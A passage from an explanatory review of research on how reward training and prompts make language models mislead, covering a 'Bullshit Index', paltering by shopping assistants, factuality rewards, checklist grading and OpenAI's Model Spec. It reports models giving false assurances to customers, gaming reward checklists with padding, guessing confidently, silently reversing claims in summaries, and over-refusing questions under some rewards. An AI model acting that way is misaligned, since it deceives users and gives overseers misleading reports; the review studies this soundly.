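To check whether the training had confused the model about the products, Liang and colleagues asked it in a separate multiple-choice question whether the product had the feature, and treated the probability it gave to "yes" as its internal belief. They found that its beliefs changed much less than its claims, and that the training had mostly weakened the connection between the two.

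They measure this connection with the Bullshit Index:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true (from 0 to 1) and what it tells the user (1 for true, 0 for false). Suppose a model is 90% sure that five products have a feature and 10% sure that five others do. If it says "yes" only for the first five, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it also says "yes" for four of the others, r falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. A model that always said the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because its claims would still depend entirely on its beliefs. A low score is therefore not proof of honesty.

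Training raised the index by 0.285 (95% interval 0.216 to 0.355). The measure of belief is rather crude, because the multiple-choice question offered only "yes" and "no", and the model had to pick one even when it had no information about a feature. The model gave false assurances even when it had information that a feature was missing, and that result doesn't depend on the measure of belief.

True statements became more misleading too. In one scenario, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the assistant named the two models that had one and said the cheaper was $302. After training, it recommended a $268 model as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement" and praised its price and popularity, without mentioning that its filter type was unknown.

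Liang and colleagues report that paltering rose by 57.8% in the shopping scenarios, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and vague "weasel words" by 26.8%. They also estimated how much each of these reduced the value customers got from their decisions. By this measure, paltering became more harmful, with its coefficient going from −0.49 to −0.89, while the coefficient for unverified claims hardly changed (−0.58 to −0.53). Meanwhile, more than 80% of the trained model's answers received the top satisfaction rating.

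The increases were much smaller outside the shop. Paltering rose by 7.9% on BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios with assistants in 100 different roles, and by 4.1% on political questions.

Liang and colleagues also used BullshitEval to test whether models mislead less if they reason step by step before answering. When told to do this, GPT-4o-mini produced 20.9% more empty rhetoric and 11.5% more paltering. Unverified claims rose by 16.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and most models used fewer weasel words. The instruction did not significantly change the Bullshit Index of GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, but both already scored above 0.95, so they had almost no room to rise.

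A language model, o3-mini, did all this labelling, and people barely agree on the labels. When ten people judged each of 30 answers, their agreement was 0.11 for paltering, 0.03 for weasel words, and 0.18 for the other two, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's label for paltering matched the majority's in 70% of cases. People may have disagreed partly because they saw only the conversation and not the facts that the assistant had left out, which makes paltering very hard to recognise. The false assurances are stronger evidence, because finding them only requires comparing the assistant's claim with a table of product features.

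### Rewarding true claims

A developer could reward facts instead of user satisfaction. If an answer makes T claims and F of them are true, the reward could be the share of claims that are true, F/T, or the number of true claims, F. Each reward has a predictable weakness.

Suppose the model considers adding a claim that has a probability p of being true. Under a reward for the share, the addition pays only if

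(F + p) / (T + 1) > F / T, which means p > F / T.

If a model is rewarded for the percentage of its claims that are true, one true sentence scores 100%, the same as fifty. Adding a claim that is less certain than the average of the others lowers the expected score, so the model does best by giving only the facts it is surest of. If the model is instead rewarded for the number of true claims, adding a claim with probability p of being true raises the expected score by p. Because p is above zero even for a wild guess, the model does best by adding claims indefinitely.

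Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe both problems in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one early model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that few details were available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers point out that a model could even recite the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

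Their solution was a reward with three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0).

The first part rewards accuracy, the second detail and the third relevance. The logarithm makes each additional fact worth less than the one before, and λ and μ set the weights. A program called VeriScore split each answer into claims and checked them against web search results. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different versions of the reward and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

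| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
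| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest share of supported claims also gave the answers that GPT-4o judged worst. Chen and colleagues found that its factual score was inflated by general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

Rewarding accuracy alone didn't shorten the answers, although the calculation above suggests it would. This may be because Chen and colleagues divided by T + 1 instead of T, to avoid dividing by zero. One true claim out of one therefore scores only 0.5, while fifty out of fifty score 0.98. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, point out that this rewards longer answers even when the weight on detail is zero.

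Answers became less detailed when Chen and colleagues trained the model to imitate the most accurate of ten drafts. The share of supported claims rose to 55.9%, but their number fell from 23.5 to 17.5. When they trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, they used only pairs of similar length, because otherwise the model learned to write much shorter answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) likewise says the detail and relevance terms are meant to avoid overly short responses.

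The version rewarded for accuracy and relevance did well on these measures. It made half as many unsupported claims as the original and more supported ones, and GPT-4o preferred its answers slightly more often than the original's. But no people checked the answers, and neither VeriScore nor the formula tests whether an answer leaves out opposing evidence.

### Rewarding complete answers

Training also has an equivalent of the instruction "be thorough". The developer writes a checklist of points that a good answer should cover and rewards the model for the weighted share its answer covers. In RubricHub, a widely used collection of such checklists, about 90% of the items are met by including something and under 9% by leaving something out.

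Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B, another small open model, on RubricHub's medical questions. Coverage quickly reached its maximum, but the answers kept getting longer and contained more false or unnecessary material. When GPT-5.4 judged without a checklist, it chose the trained model's answers over the original model's only 10.6% of the time.

The researchers then added a second measure, precision, which is the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. They combined it with coverage in a weighted harmonic mean. With equal weights, this is

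reward = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage).

An answer with 90% coverage and 20% precision scores 0.33. An ordinary average would give it 0.55 and so penalize padding much less. With the new reward, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers 68.0% of the time, and they covered about as much of the checklist at well under half the length. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, the preference rate rose from 22.1% to 74.1%.

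This shows that asking for completeness needn't produce padding if the reward also penalizes padding. But a sentence counts as necessary only if it helps to cover a point on the checklist. If the checklist omits trials that found no effect, a sentence about them lowers the score.

Models can also exploit a corrected reward. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for covering the points people had made. It wrote far too many critiques and did worse on other tests. When the researchers rewarded a combination of coverage and precision instead, the model eventually began repeating the same critique, so they told the grader to check for repetition first.

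### Do the gains hold up?

Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of five published methods for making models more factual, including the one by Chen and colleagues. They found no substantial gain over the original model on a common set of tests. The only significant improvement not due to extremely short answers was a rise of 0.017 in a combined score for biographies, on a scale from 0 to 1.

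Their results include extreme examples of both short and evasive answers. A method called FAITH, trained on questions with very short correct answers, had the highest share of supported claims of all the models, but it made an average of only 0.6 claims when asked for a biography. Another method, FLAME, seemed more accurate on difficult factual questions, getting 21.5% of those it attempted right, up from 18.1%. But it also declined more of them, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 3.4% to 3.2%.

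The methods that produced long biographies also padded 36% to 46% of them with claims that were true but irrelevant. The method by Chen and colleagues was at the bottom of that range, so this comparison doesn't show that its reward caused more padding. But its reward rose with the number of irrelevant facts, because the accuracy part outweighed the relevance part.

The reproduction does not refute the original results, because Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, adjusted only a small set of added weights, and gave Chen and colleagues' method a tenth of its published number of training steps. The scores also depend on the source used to check the claims. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote at length. That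 drop is much larger than most of the differences between methods, so a developer who changed sources could easily mistake the effect for an improvement in the model.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that grading short factual answers as either right or wrong encourages models to make things up. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

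Suppose that a correct answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, then

expected score for guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected score for "I don't know" = 0.

Guessing has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Even a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being someone's birthday. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues sampled ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

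The result changes if wrong answers cost points. With a penalty of c,

expected score for guessing = p − (1 − p) × c,

which is above zero only if

p > c / (1 + c).

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the penalty for a wrong answer has to be c = t / (1 − t), which is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold and the penalty in the question, so that the model can adjust how cautiously it answers. (The 2025 version of their paper gives 2 points for 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

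Giving points for abstaining has a similar effect and can go too far. KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. On this part of its reward, answering pays only if

2p − (1 − p) > 1, which means p > 2/3.

A small model is rarely that likely to be right about an obscure fact. Amatya and colleagues' model ended up refusing to answer when they used the learning rate in the published code or skipped the initial stage of imitating examples. It did not end up refusing when they included that stage and used a different learning rate.

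The derivation shows the best strategy under each scoring rule, but not how closely real models follow it. A model also needs a fair estimate of p to use a threshold well, and models' stated confidence is often a poor guide to p. The argument also applies to models with web search, since a search may find nothing and a guess will still score better than an abstention. A version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), makes the same case against accuracy-based evaluation. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

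### Changing what a source says

Training can also make a model describe a document inaccurately, even when it has been given the text. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, gave models short reports to summarise, each presented as the conclusion of a large study. The reports came in 940 pairs, identical except that one made a claim the model would accept and the other made a conflicting claim, such as health misinformation.

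A summary counted as faithful if it conveyed the claim as written, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. The researchers define

FaithGap = share of faithful summaries when the model agrees − share when it disagrees.

All the models had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, and faithfully summarised only 66.7% of the reports it disagreed with. Some models hedged or refused, while others silently reversed the claim, so the reader would think the report had found the opposite.

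The developers of Tulu and OLMo, two open model families, publish versions from different stages of training. In the first stage the model imitates example answers, and in the second it learns from pairs of answers in which one is preferred. The table shows the gap after each stage.

| Model | After imitating examples | After learning from preferred answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
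| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

The failures also became harder to notice. On safety-related topics, the larger Tulu model silently reversed 6.2% of the conflicting claims after the first stage and 46.9% after the second, while hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

To test whether safety data was the cause, Zahraei and colleagues trained their own models with and without it. Removing it made summaries on safety-related topics more faithful, by 7.5 percentage points after the second stage. But the overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, because summaries in factual and mathematical categories became slightly less faithful. Removing the data is also hardly a practical remedy, because it cut the model's average score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4.

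A reward model from the Tulu project usually scored the faithful summary higher, but it did so less often on safety-related topics (78.6% of pairs) than on subjective ones (97.4%). The pressure to be faithful was therefore weakest where the models were least faithful. When the researchers rebuilt the training pairs so that the faithful summary was always preferred, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Because they reran only the second stage, this result is better evidence than the comparison between stages that the choice of preferred answers matters.

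Some departures from a source may protect readers. A summary that says a report "claims" a false cure works, when the report said "confirmed", probably doesn't harm anyone, but it counts as a failure in the study. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, most of the failures were hedges of this kind, and only 2 of 4,592 summaries reversed the claim. Reversing a claim is much harder to defend, because readers can't find out whether a report is reliable if the model has corrected its conclusion without saying so.

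Asking for faithfulness in the prompt helped most models, with a median improvement of 8.8 percentage points, but made five of the fifteen tested worse. Without this instruction, Gemma 3 12B often conveyed the disputed claim accurately and then added a separate disclaimer. The instruction prohibited adding any "knowledge, opinion, or judgment", which ruled out the disclaimer. Gemma's share of faithful summaries on social and safety topics fell by 26.3 percentage points.

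## Theory: why a virtue becomes a surface feature

A chatbot that makes up statistics for a campaign and a summary that puts a finding in the wrong tense may go wrong for quite different reasons. Such failures have at least five plausible explanations. Several could apply to the same answer, but they predict different things about when an instruction will do harm and what would prevent it.

### Rewarding the visible signs

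A rater can count an answer's citations in seconds but may need an hour to check whether they support it. Training can therefore reward the signs of a virtue, such as many facts, exact figures and a confident tone, more easily than the virtue itself.

This is an example of Goodhart's law. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits Strathern (1997) with the more familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Its example is colonial Hanoi, where officials paid a bounty for rat tails, and catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

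*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the idea to the length of answers. If informative answers tend to be both better and longer, a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Training with it will then produce longer answers that are no better.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the probability of very large gaps between the measure and the goal. Citations may be prone to the strong form, because a question has a limited number of relevant sources but a model can add irrelevant ones almost without limit.

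Checklists show why the signs of a virtue are easier to reward than the virtue itself. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out that a checklist can include the facts an answer should contain but not every way it might mislead. They trained a small model on medical checklists with a fairly accurate grader, then had three leading models compare its answers with the original model's. Judges using the checklist preferred the trained model on about 86% of questions, while judges without it preferred the original on about 78%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

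Reward models can also exaggerate slight preferences in their training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote answers to increase one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or the number of vague claims. On average, these features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. In the reward models' training data, an answer with jargon beat one without it only 54.4% of the time.

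If this explanation is right, the bad habits should appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for a virtue, and they should weaken when the reward measures the virtue more directly. Ryu and colleagues found good evidence for the second prediction. Before training, 46.6% of their model's sentences on medical questions were both correct and necessary. A reward for covering the checklist cut this to 25.5%. Adding two general items to the checklist, one for accuracy and one against anything "included only to sound thorough", raised it only to 27.6%. When the researchers instead checked every sentence for accuracy and necessity, the share rose to 53.2%.

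The two general items may have failed because they were a small part of the score. Checklists averaged about 26 items in the sample Mahmoud and colleagues analysed from the same collection. A long answer would also rarely satisfy an item that requires every claim to be correct, so removing one error would usually not raise the score.

Penalising one sign can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a penalty for length made a small model's answers shorter, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Training without the penalty changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy.

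This is strong evidence about rewards but only indirect evidence about prompts. A model trained this way may respond to "give evidence" with whatever raters accepted as evidence during training. Naboulsi's citation experiment fits this idea fairly well, since asking for citations increased invented citations in models trained to follow instructions but reduced them in three of the four base models.

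### Running out of good claims

A model may also run out of correct information. If it states its highest-confidence claims first, each further claim is less likely to be true, so asking for more claims lowers average accuracy even if nothing else changes.

The persuasion experiments give a rough idea of how quickly this could happen. If a longer answer contains all the claims of a shorter one, then

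accuracy of the extra claims = (N₂ × a₂ − N₁ × a₁) / (N₂ − N₁),

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of claims in the shorter and longer answers, and a₁ and a₂ are the shares that are accurate. The March 2025 GPT-4o made about 10 claims at 78% accuracy under the other prompts and about 25 at 62% under the information prompt. So

accuracy of the extra claims = (25 × 0.62 − 10 × 0.78) / 15 = 7.7 / 15 ≈ 51%.

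The same calculation gives 82% for the older GPT-4o in the third experiment and 29% for Grok-3. These figures are only illustrative, because they assume that the first claims stay the same under the information prompt, which may well have produced a completely different set. If the prompt made all 25 of GPT-4o's claims equally unreliable, the extra ones would be 62% accurate, like the rest.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* tested this explanation against two others, using biographies written by GPT-4o. The first was that early mistakes cause later ones. When the researchers put errors into the first sentence, the sentences after it were still 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% normally. The second was that models make more mistakes after writing a lot of text. But a 200-word section on someone's career was about equally accurate whether it followed a short or a long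 section on another subject.

How much the model had to write about one subject did matter. When it wrote 400 words on a single part of someone's life, its accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points lower than when it split 400 words between two parts. We would expect this if the model was running out of facts.

But the effect was small. If the number of facts grew in proportion to length, the extra facts in the 500-word biographies were still about 90% accurate. The persuading chatbots may have run out of facts sooner because they needed specific, unfamiliar ones that all supported one side. If they didn't, something else must have lowered their accuracy.

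Training with checklists fits this explanation less well. Mahmoud and colleagues' model made more false claims as it learned to include more of the required content, but its error rate was almost unrelated to how much of that content it included. It seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

A shortage of facts also can't explain why a model would misstate an abstract in its prompt or leave out a trial it has information about. If that shortage were the cause, the errors should be false claims, and they should become much rarer when someone supplies enough good evidence.

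### Evidence as a means or as a limit

When a model is instructed to persuade, adding "use evidence" specifies how it should argue but doesn't require it to stop arguing for a position that the evidence contradicts. The model still selects claims that serve the goal of persuading, and their truth matters only if it affects the reader's response.

Suppose a chatbot promoting the sleep supplement can choose from four claims. It is true that two trials found the supplement worked, that three trials found no effect, and that people have used it for centuries. The fourth claim, that most doctors recommend it, is false but persuasive. A chatbot that treats evidence as a means of persuasion will use every claim except the one about the trials that found no effect. If it may use only true claims, it has to drop the claim about doctors, but it still has no reason to mention those three trials.

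A limit would have to cover the whole answer to bring in the unfavourable trials, for example by requiring the strongest evidence against the supplement. The alternative is to change the goal to giving the reader an accurate picture, which including those trials would help achieve.

The experiments with readers mostly fit this account. Costello and colleagues' truth constraint removed most of GPT-4o's false claims, but people's belief in the conspiracy theories still increased. A goal can also affect how a model presents facts as well as which ones it chooses. The models in JANUS kept nearly all the unfavourable facts but slanted their order and wording.

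This explanation fits the summaries in Peters and Chin-Yee's study poorly, since nobody gave those models a side to defend. Attributing the summaries to a hidden goal learned in training, such as pleasing the reader, would require independent evidence of that goal, because otherwise the explanation would fit almost any result.

### A style that sounds certain

Words such as "accurate" and "authoritative" may also lead a model to adopt a register, a style of language that suits a particular setting. Encyclopaedias and textbooks tend to state things flatly, so a model asked for accuracy might imitate their tone without checking anything more carefully.

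Language models may connect truth with style. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) suggests that they group together sources that tend to be truthful, partly because those sources write alike. The paper leaves open whether the grouping tracks truth itself or only superficial features of truthful text.

Models also have stylistic habits that could produce overgeneralisation. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared models with people across several kinds of writing and found that, with a few exceptions, the models used the past tense less. If a model already tends to write "patients improve" rather than "patients improved", a prompt that strengthens its usual style could make overgeneralisation worse.

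However, formal writing can also be cautious. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), models given a neutral context wrote formally but hedged unusually often. A request for accuracy might therefore produce either the certainty of a textbook or the caution of a journal article.

Research on models' inner workings shows that how certain they sound can change separately from how certain they are. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a single direction in the internal activity of three small models that controlled how doubtful their answers sounded. Pushing the activity along this direction added hedges, and pushing it the opposite way removed them. The researchers measured the models' actual uncertainty by how much the meaning of their answers varied when they answered repeatedly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation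 between this measure and how doubtful the answers sounded ranged from 0.05 to 0.59, depending on the questions.

Sounding certain may also be the default. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one. Is it in the blue one? The right answer is that it might be. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of such cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it gave a score from 1 to 5.

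The researchers then suppressed 20 internal features linked to uncertainty, and the model stopped hedging on puzzles where it had hedged correctly. Suppressing 20 features linked to certainty did not change how certain it sounded. Hedging therefore seems to depend on a small mechanism that has to become active, at least in this one small model.

A word like "authoritative" could plausibly keep that mechanism from activating, but a limited search in December 2026 found no experiment that tested this. The information prompt in the British study asked for an authoritative presentation along with other things, so its results can't isolate the effect of tone.

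The closest evidence from prompts counts somewhat against the hypothesis. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three models rewrote personal stories. Asking them to improve a story changed its style about as much as asking them to rewrite it, so the word "improve" seems to have had very little effect. An instruction to preserve the author's voice reduced the change by 32%. But "improve" isn't a request for accuracy, and the study didn't measure whether the stories became less truthful.

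### What does "thorough" ask for?

"Be thorough" can mean "cover everything that matters" or "say everything you can". A doctor who asks a colleague for a thorough account of a drug usually wants the first. A model has to infer which meaning is intended, and its training may favour the second.

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explains why this can mislead people even when every statement is true. He argues that people normally treat conversation as cooperative and expect each other to follow certain maxims. The maxims of quantity are to be as informative as the conversation requires, and no more. The maxims of quality are not to say what you believe is false or "that for which you lack adequate evidence".

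Listeners use these expectations to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. In one of Grice's examples, someone asks how a friend is getting on at his new job in a bank. Another person replies that the friend likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The speaker hasn't called the friend dishonest, but mentioning prison would be pointless without some reason, so the listener looks for one.

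The same reasoning can lead a reader astray in the supplement example:

- The answer mentions two favourable trials. The reader expects it to be as informative as necessary, and concludes that there were no important trials on the other side.
- The answer lists thirty facts. The reader expects each one to have a point, and concludes that the chemistry and the mouse experiments are good evidence that the supplement works.

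Both conclusions would be reasonable if a cooperative expert had written the answer. Grice notes that too much information may mislead people who assume it was given for a particular reason, and that someone who quietly breaks a maxim may mislead. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), which formalizes the maxims for language models, counts both padding and omission as violations of the maxim of quantity.

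This also explains the difference between paltering and lying. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barb is asked about Paul's party and says that she has to work. She is lying if she doesn't have to work. If she does, but knows that she is going to the party anyway, she may be misleading the other person, but she isn't lying.

The maxims can conflict too. Grice describes a speaker who can't be as informative as required without saying something he lacks evidence for. "Give me an exact figure" puts a model in this position when nobody has measured the figure. A speaker can avoid misleading anyone by saying openly that he doesn't know, but a model can't do this when it has to fill in a form that requires a number.

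Confidence matters as well as quantity. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) argues that the two sets of maxims together require a speaker to put no more weight on a claim than the evidence supports. It contrasts the claim that "some studies suggest" lack of sleep may impair one kind of memory with the claim that lack of sleep "without question" damages every area of thought. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human feedback distorts the maxims, for instance by replacing the aim of giving the right amount of information with a preference for length. The argument is philosophical, but it fits the evidence on what reward models prefer.

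If ambiguity is the problem, different models should interpret the same word differently, and a clearer instruction should help. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 requirements across three tasks and found that models could often guess the ones a prompt left out, but inconsistently, and that the guesses were more likely to fail after a model update. Differences in interpretation could also explain why Claude improved under Peters and Chin-Yee's accuracy prompt while most other models got worse.

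Spelling out all the requirements in one prompt also made the models perform worse, so a developer would have to choose the few that matter most, such as mentioning evidence that would change the conclusion.

### Could better models outgrow the problem?

A sceptic might say that these results need no special theory. Some may be ordinary prompt sensitivity, since models respond unpredictably to small changes in wording. The rest may be the many mistakes that older or smaller models make, which will disappear as models improve.

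Some evidence supports this. Peters and Chin-Yee's step-by-step prompt, which doesn't mention accuracy, also made some models overgeneralise more and others less. Some older biases have faded or reversed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an older reward model favoured wordy answers, while newer ones can overcorrect and penalise them. Mazzaccara and colleagues cite research in which larger models and step-by-step reasoning reduced overconfidence.

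But random sensitivity should push results in both directions, whereas in the British experiments the information prompt lowered accuracy for every leading model examined separately. Weak capability also can't explain the results of Ryu and colleagues, who started from the same model each time and changed only the reward.

Larger models can also learn to exploit a bad reward. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their training with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters and an error-prone grader. At first, stronger judges unanimously rejected about 39% of the newly earned checklist points. That share rose by about 25 percentage points during training, much as it had for the 7-billion-parameter model. All three models are small by current standards, so the largest models might behave differently.

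Better models will probably invent fewer facts, because they will take longer to run out of true ones. They may still choose facts to suit a goal, since knowing more gives them more to choose from.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A ban on false claims would reduce errors whether the model lacked facts, was pursuing a goal or habitually sounded certain, so its success wouldn't show which of these was the cause. A better experiment would change one suspected cause at a time and compare answers with and without the epistemic instruction each time.

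| Change to the experiment | Result that would count in favour | Explanation supported |
|---|---|---|
| Test versions of a model from before and after training on ratings | The instruction does harm only after the training | Training rewards visible signs |
| Supply plenty of checked evidence for both sides | The extra false claims nearly disappear | The model runs out of good claims |
| Tell the model to inform instead of persuade | The extra one-sidedness nearly disappears | Evidence serves the goal |
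| Ask for an encyclopaedia's style but not for accuracy | Answers lose hedges and limits just as they do when the prompt asks for accuracy | The words call up a register |
| Replace "thorough" with a short description of what to cover | The harm disappears and models behave more alike | The word is ambiguous |
| Try many paraphrases and several generations of models | The effect changes direction between paraphrases, or shrinks with each generation | Prompt sensitivity or weak capability |

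The most useful test for explaining the persuasion results would be to give the chatbot the evidence and still ask it to persuade. If it then made few false claims but still left out the other side, a shortage of facts would explain the earlier false claims, and the goal of persuading would explain the omissions. If it kept making false claims despite having plenty of true ones available, a shortage of facts could not be the main cause.

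## Written specifications: wording that leaves room for the failure

A model specification has room to define a virtue such as thoroughness, with reasons and examples, while a prompt can do little more than name it. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for much more than accuracy in their specifications, and they prohibit some ways of misleading people with true statements. But some of these clauses apply only when the model misleads on purpose, and others describe how an answer looks rather than what a reader will understand from it.

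### What OpenAI asked for in 2025

OpenAI (2025) set detailed rules on honesty in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which it has revised at least twice since. The table shows what some of those rules left open.

| Subject | What OpenAI asked for | What this left open |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding" | Omissions that aren't deliberate |
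| Selective emphasis | None in pursuit of "an agenda of its own" | Selection that serves someone else's request |
| Balance | Attention in proportion to each view's "level of acceptance and evidential support" | Popular views with little evidence |
| Uncertain numbers | Round numbers, ranges and words such as "about" | Requests for an exact figure |
| Uncertain details | Leave them out if they are "not essential" | Caveats that the model considers inessential |
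| Length | "thorough and detailed responses that are informative and educational" | How many claims a reader can check |

The clause on omission comes closest to requiring answer-level accuracy, because it concerns what the user will understand. But it covers only deliberate omissions, so it doesn't apply to a model that leaves out three trials because it stopped searching too early. A grader who sees only the answer can't tell whether an omission was deliberate, so the clause would be easier to enforce without that condition.

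OpenAI also warned against overly long answers, but mostly because they waste the user's time and the developer's money. It came closer to describing flooding in its rules for voice conversations, where it marked a long list of party-planning advice as a violation because the list "overloads user with detail". A written list of thirty facts about a supplement could overload a reader in the same way.

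Each clause's authority matters as well as its wording. OpenAI's "Do not lie" section, which includes the clause on omission, was a user-level rule, so only an explicit instruction can override it. The advice on expressing uncertainty was a guideline, which context alone can override. A model could therefore treat "give an exact figure" as permission to drop the range, although the user may only have wanted a useful estimate. But "give lots of evidence" doesn't explicitly tell the model to hide unfavourable trials, so the rule against omission should still apply.

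Required forms are a harder case. OpenAI told the model to answer as well as it could in the requested format, and to break the format only if following it would violate a higher-level instruction. This exception doesn't clearly cover a developer's form that leaves no honest answer, because the form ranks above a user-level rule. The ban on lying does cover it, but the model has to detect that the ban conflicts with the format rule. GPT-5.5 invented an answer every time Usman gave it such a form, though nobody has shown that OpenAI's wording was the reason.

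### Examples and rankings

Examples can undermine the rule they illustrate. In the section on uncertainty, OpenAI called it a violation to say that exactly 127 species of large animals died out in the last ice age, and preferred "over 100" or "100-150". But the same section included an approved answer that gave Paraguay's population as "approximately 6,972,807".

This answer does name its source and date. The rejected answer gave the 2022 census figure of 6,109,644, which OpenAI considered out of date. The two figures differ by about 863,000, or 14%, far more than a population normally grows in three years. A careful answer would have given a rounded figure and mentioned the disagreement. A model trained on this example might learn to prefer a recent figure from the web and put "approximately" in front of it.

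OpenAI also ranked possible outcomes from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. Declining to answer ranks above being wrong, which avoids the main problem that Kalai and colleagues found in right-or-wrong grading. But the ranking doesn't specify how much worse each outcome is than the one before it, and someone has to choose those numbers before using it as a training reward.

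Suppose a confident right answer scores 1 and no answer scores 0. A hedged answer scores 0.8 if right and −1 if wrong, and a confident wrong answer scores −2. If the model has a probability p of being right, then

expected score for a confident answer = p − 2 × (1 − p) = 3p − 2

expected score for a hedged answer = 0.8p − (1 − p) = 1.8p − 1.

The model does best by declining below about 56%, hedging between 56% and 83%, and answering confidently above that. Now suppose a hedged right answer scores only 0.5 and a confident wrong one −1.1. The ranking is the same, but

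expected score for a confident answer = p − 1.1 × (1 − p) = 2.1p − 1.1

expected score for a hedged answer = 0.5p − (1 − p) = 1.5p − 1.

Hedging is now never the model's best option. The model scores highest by declining when it is less than about 52% sure and answering confidently when it is more sure, so it would state a claim it was 55% sure of as fact. These scores are invented, but they show that two developers could follow the same ranking and train models that express uncertainty quite differently.

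### The October 2026 rewrite

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced main sections of its Model Spec, such as "Seek the truth together", "Do the best work" and "Use appropriate style", with five values, according to a comparison by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also removed most of its detailed rules on style. OpenAI deliberately left many such details to users' preferences, so the right length for an answer now depends more on what the model thinks the user wants.

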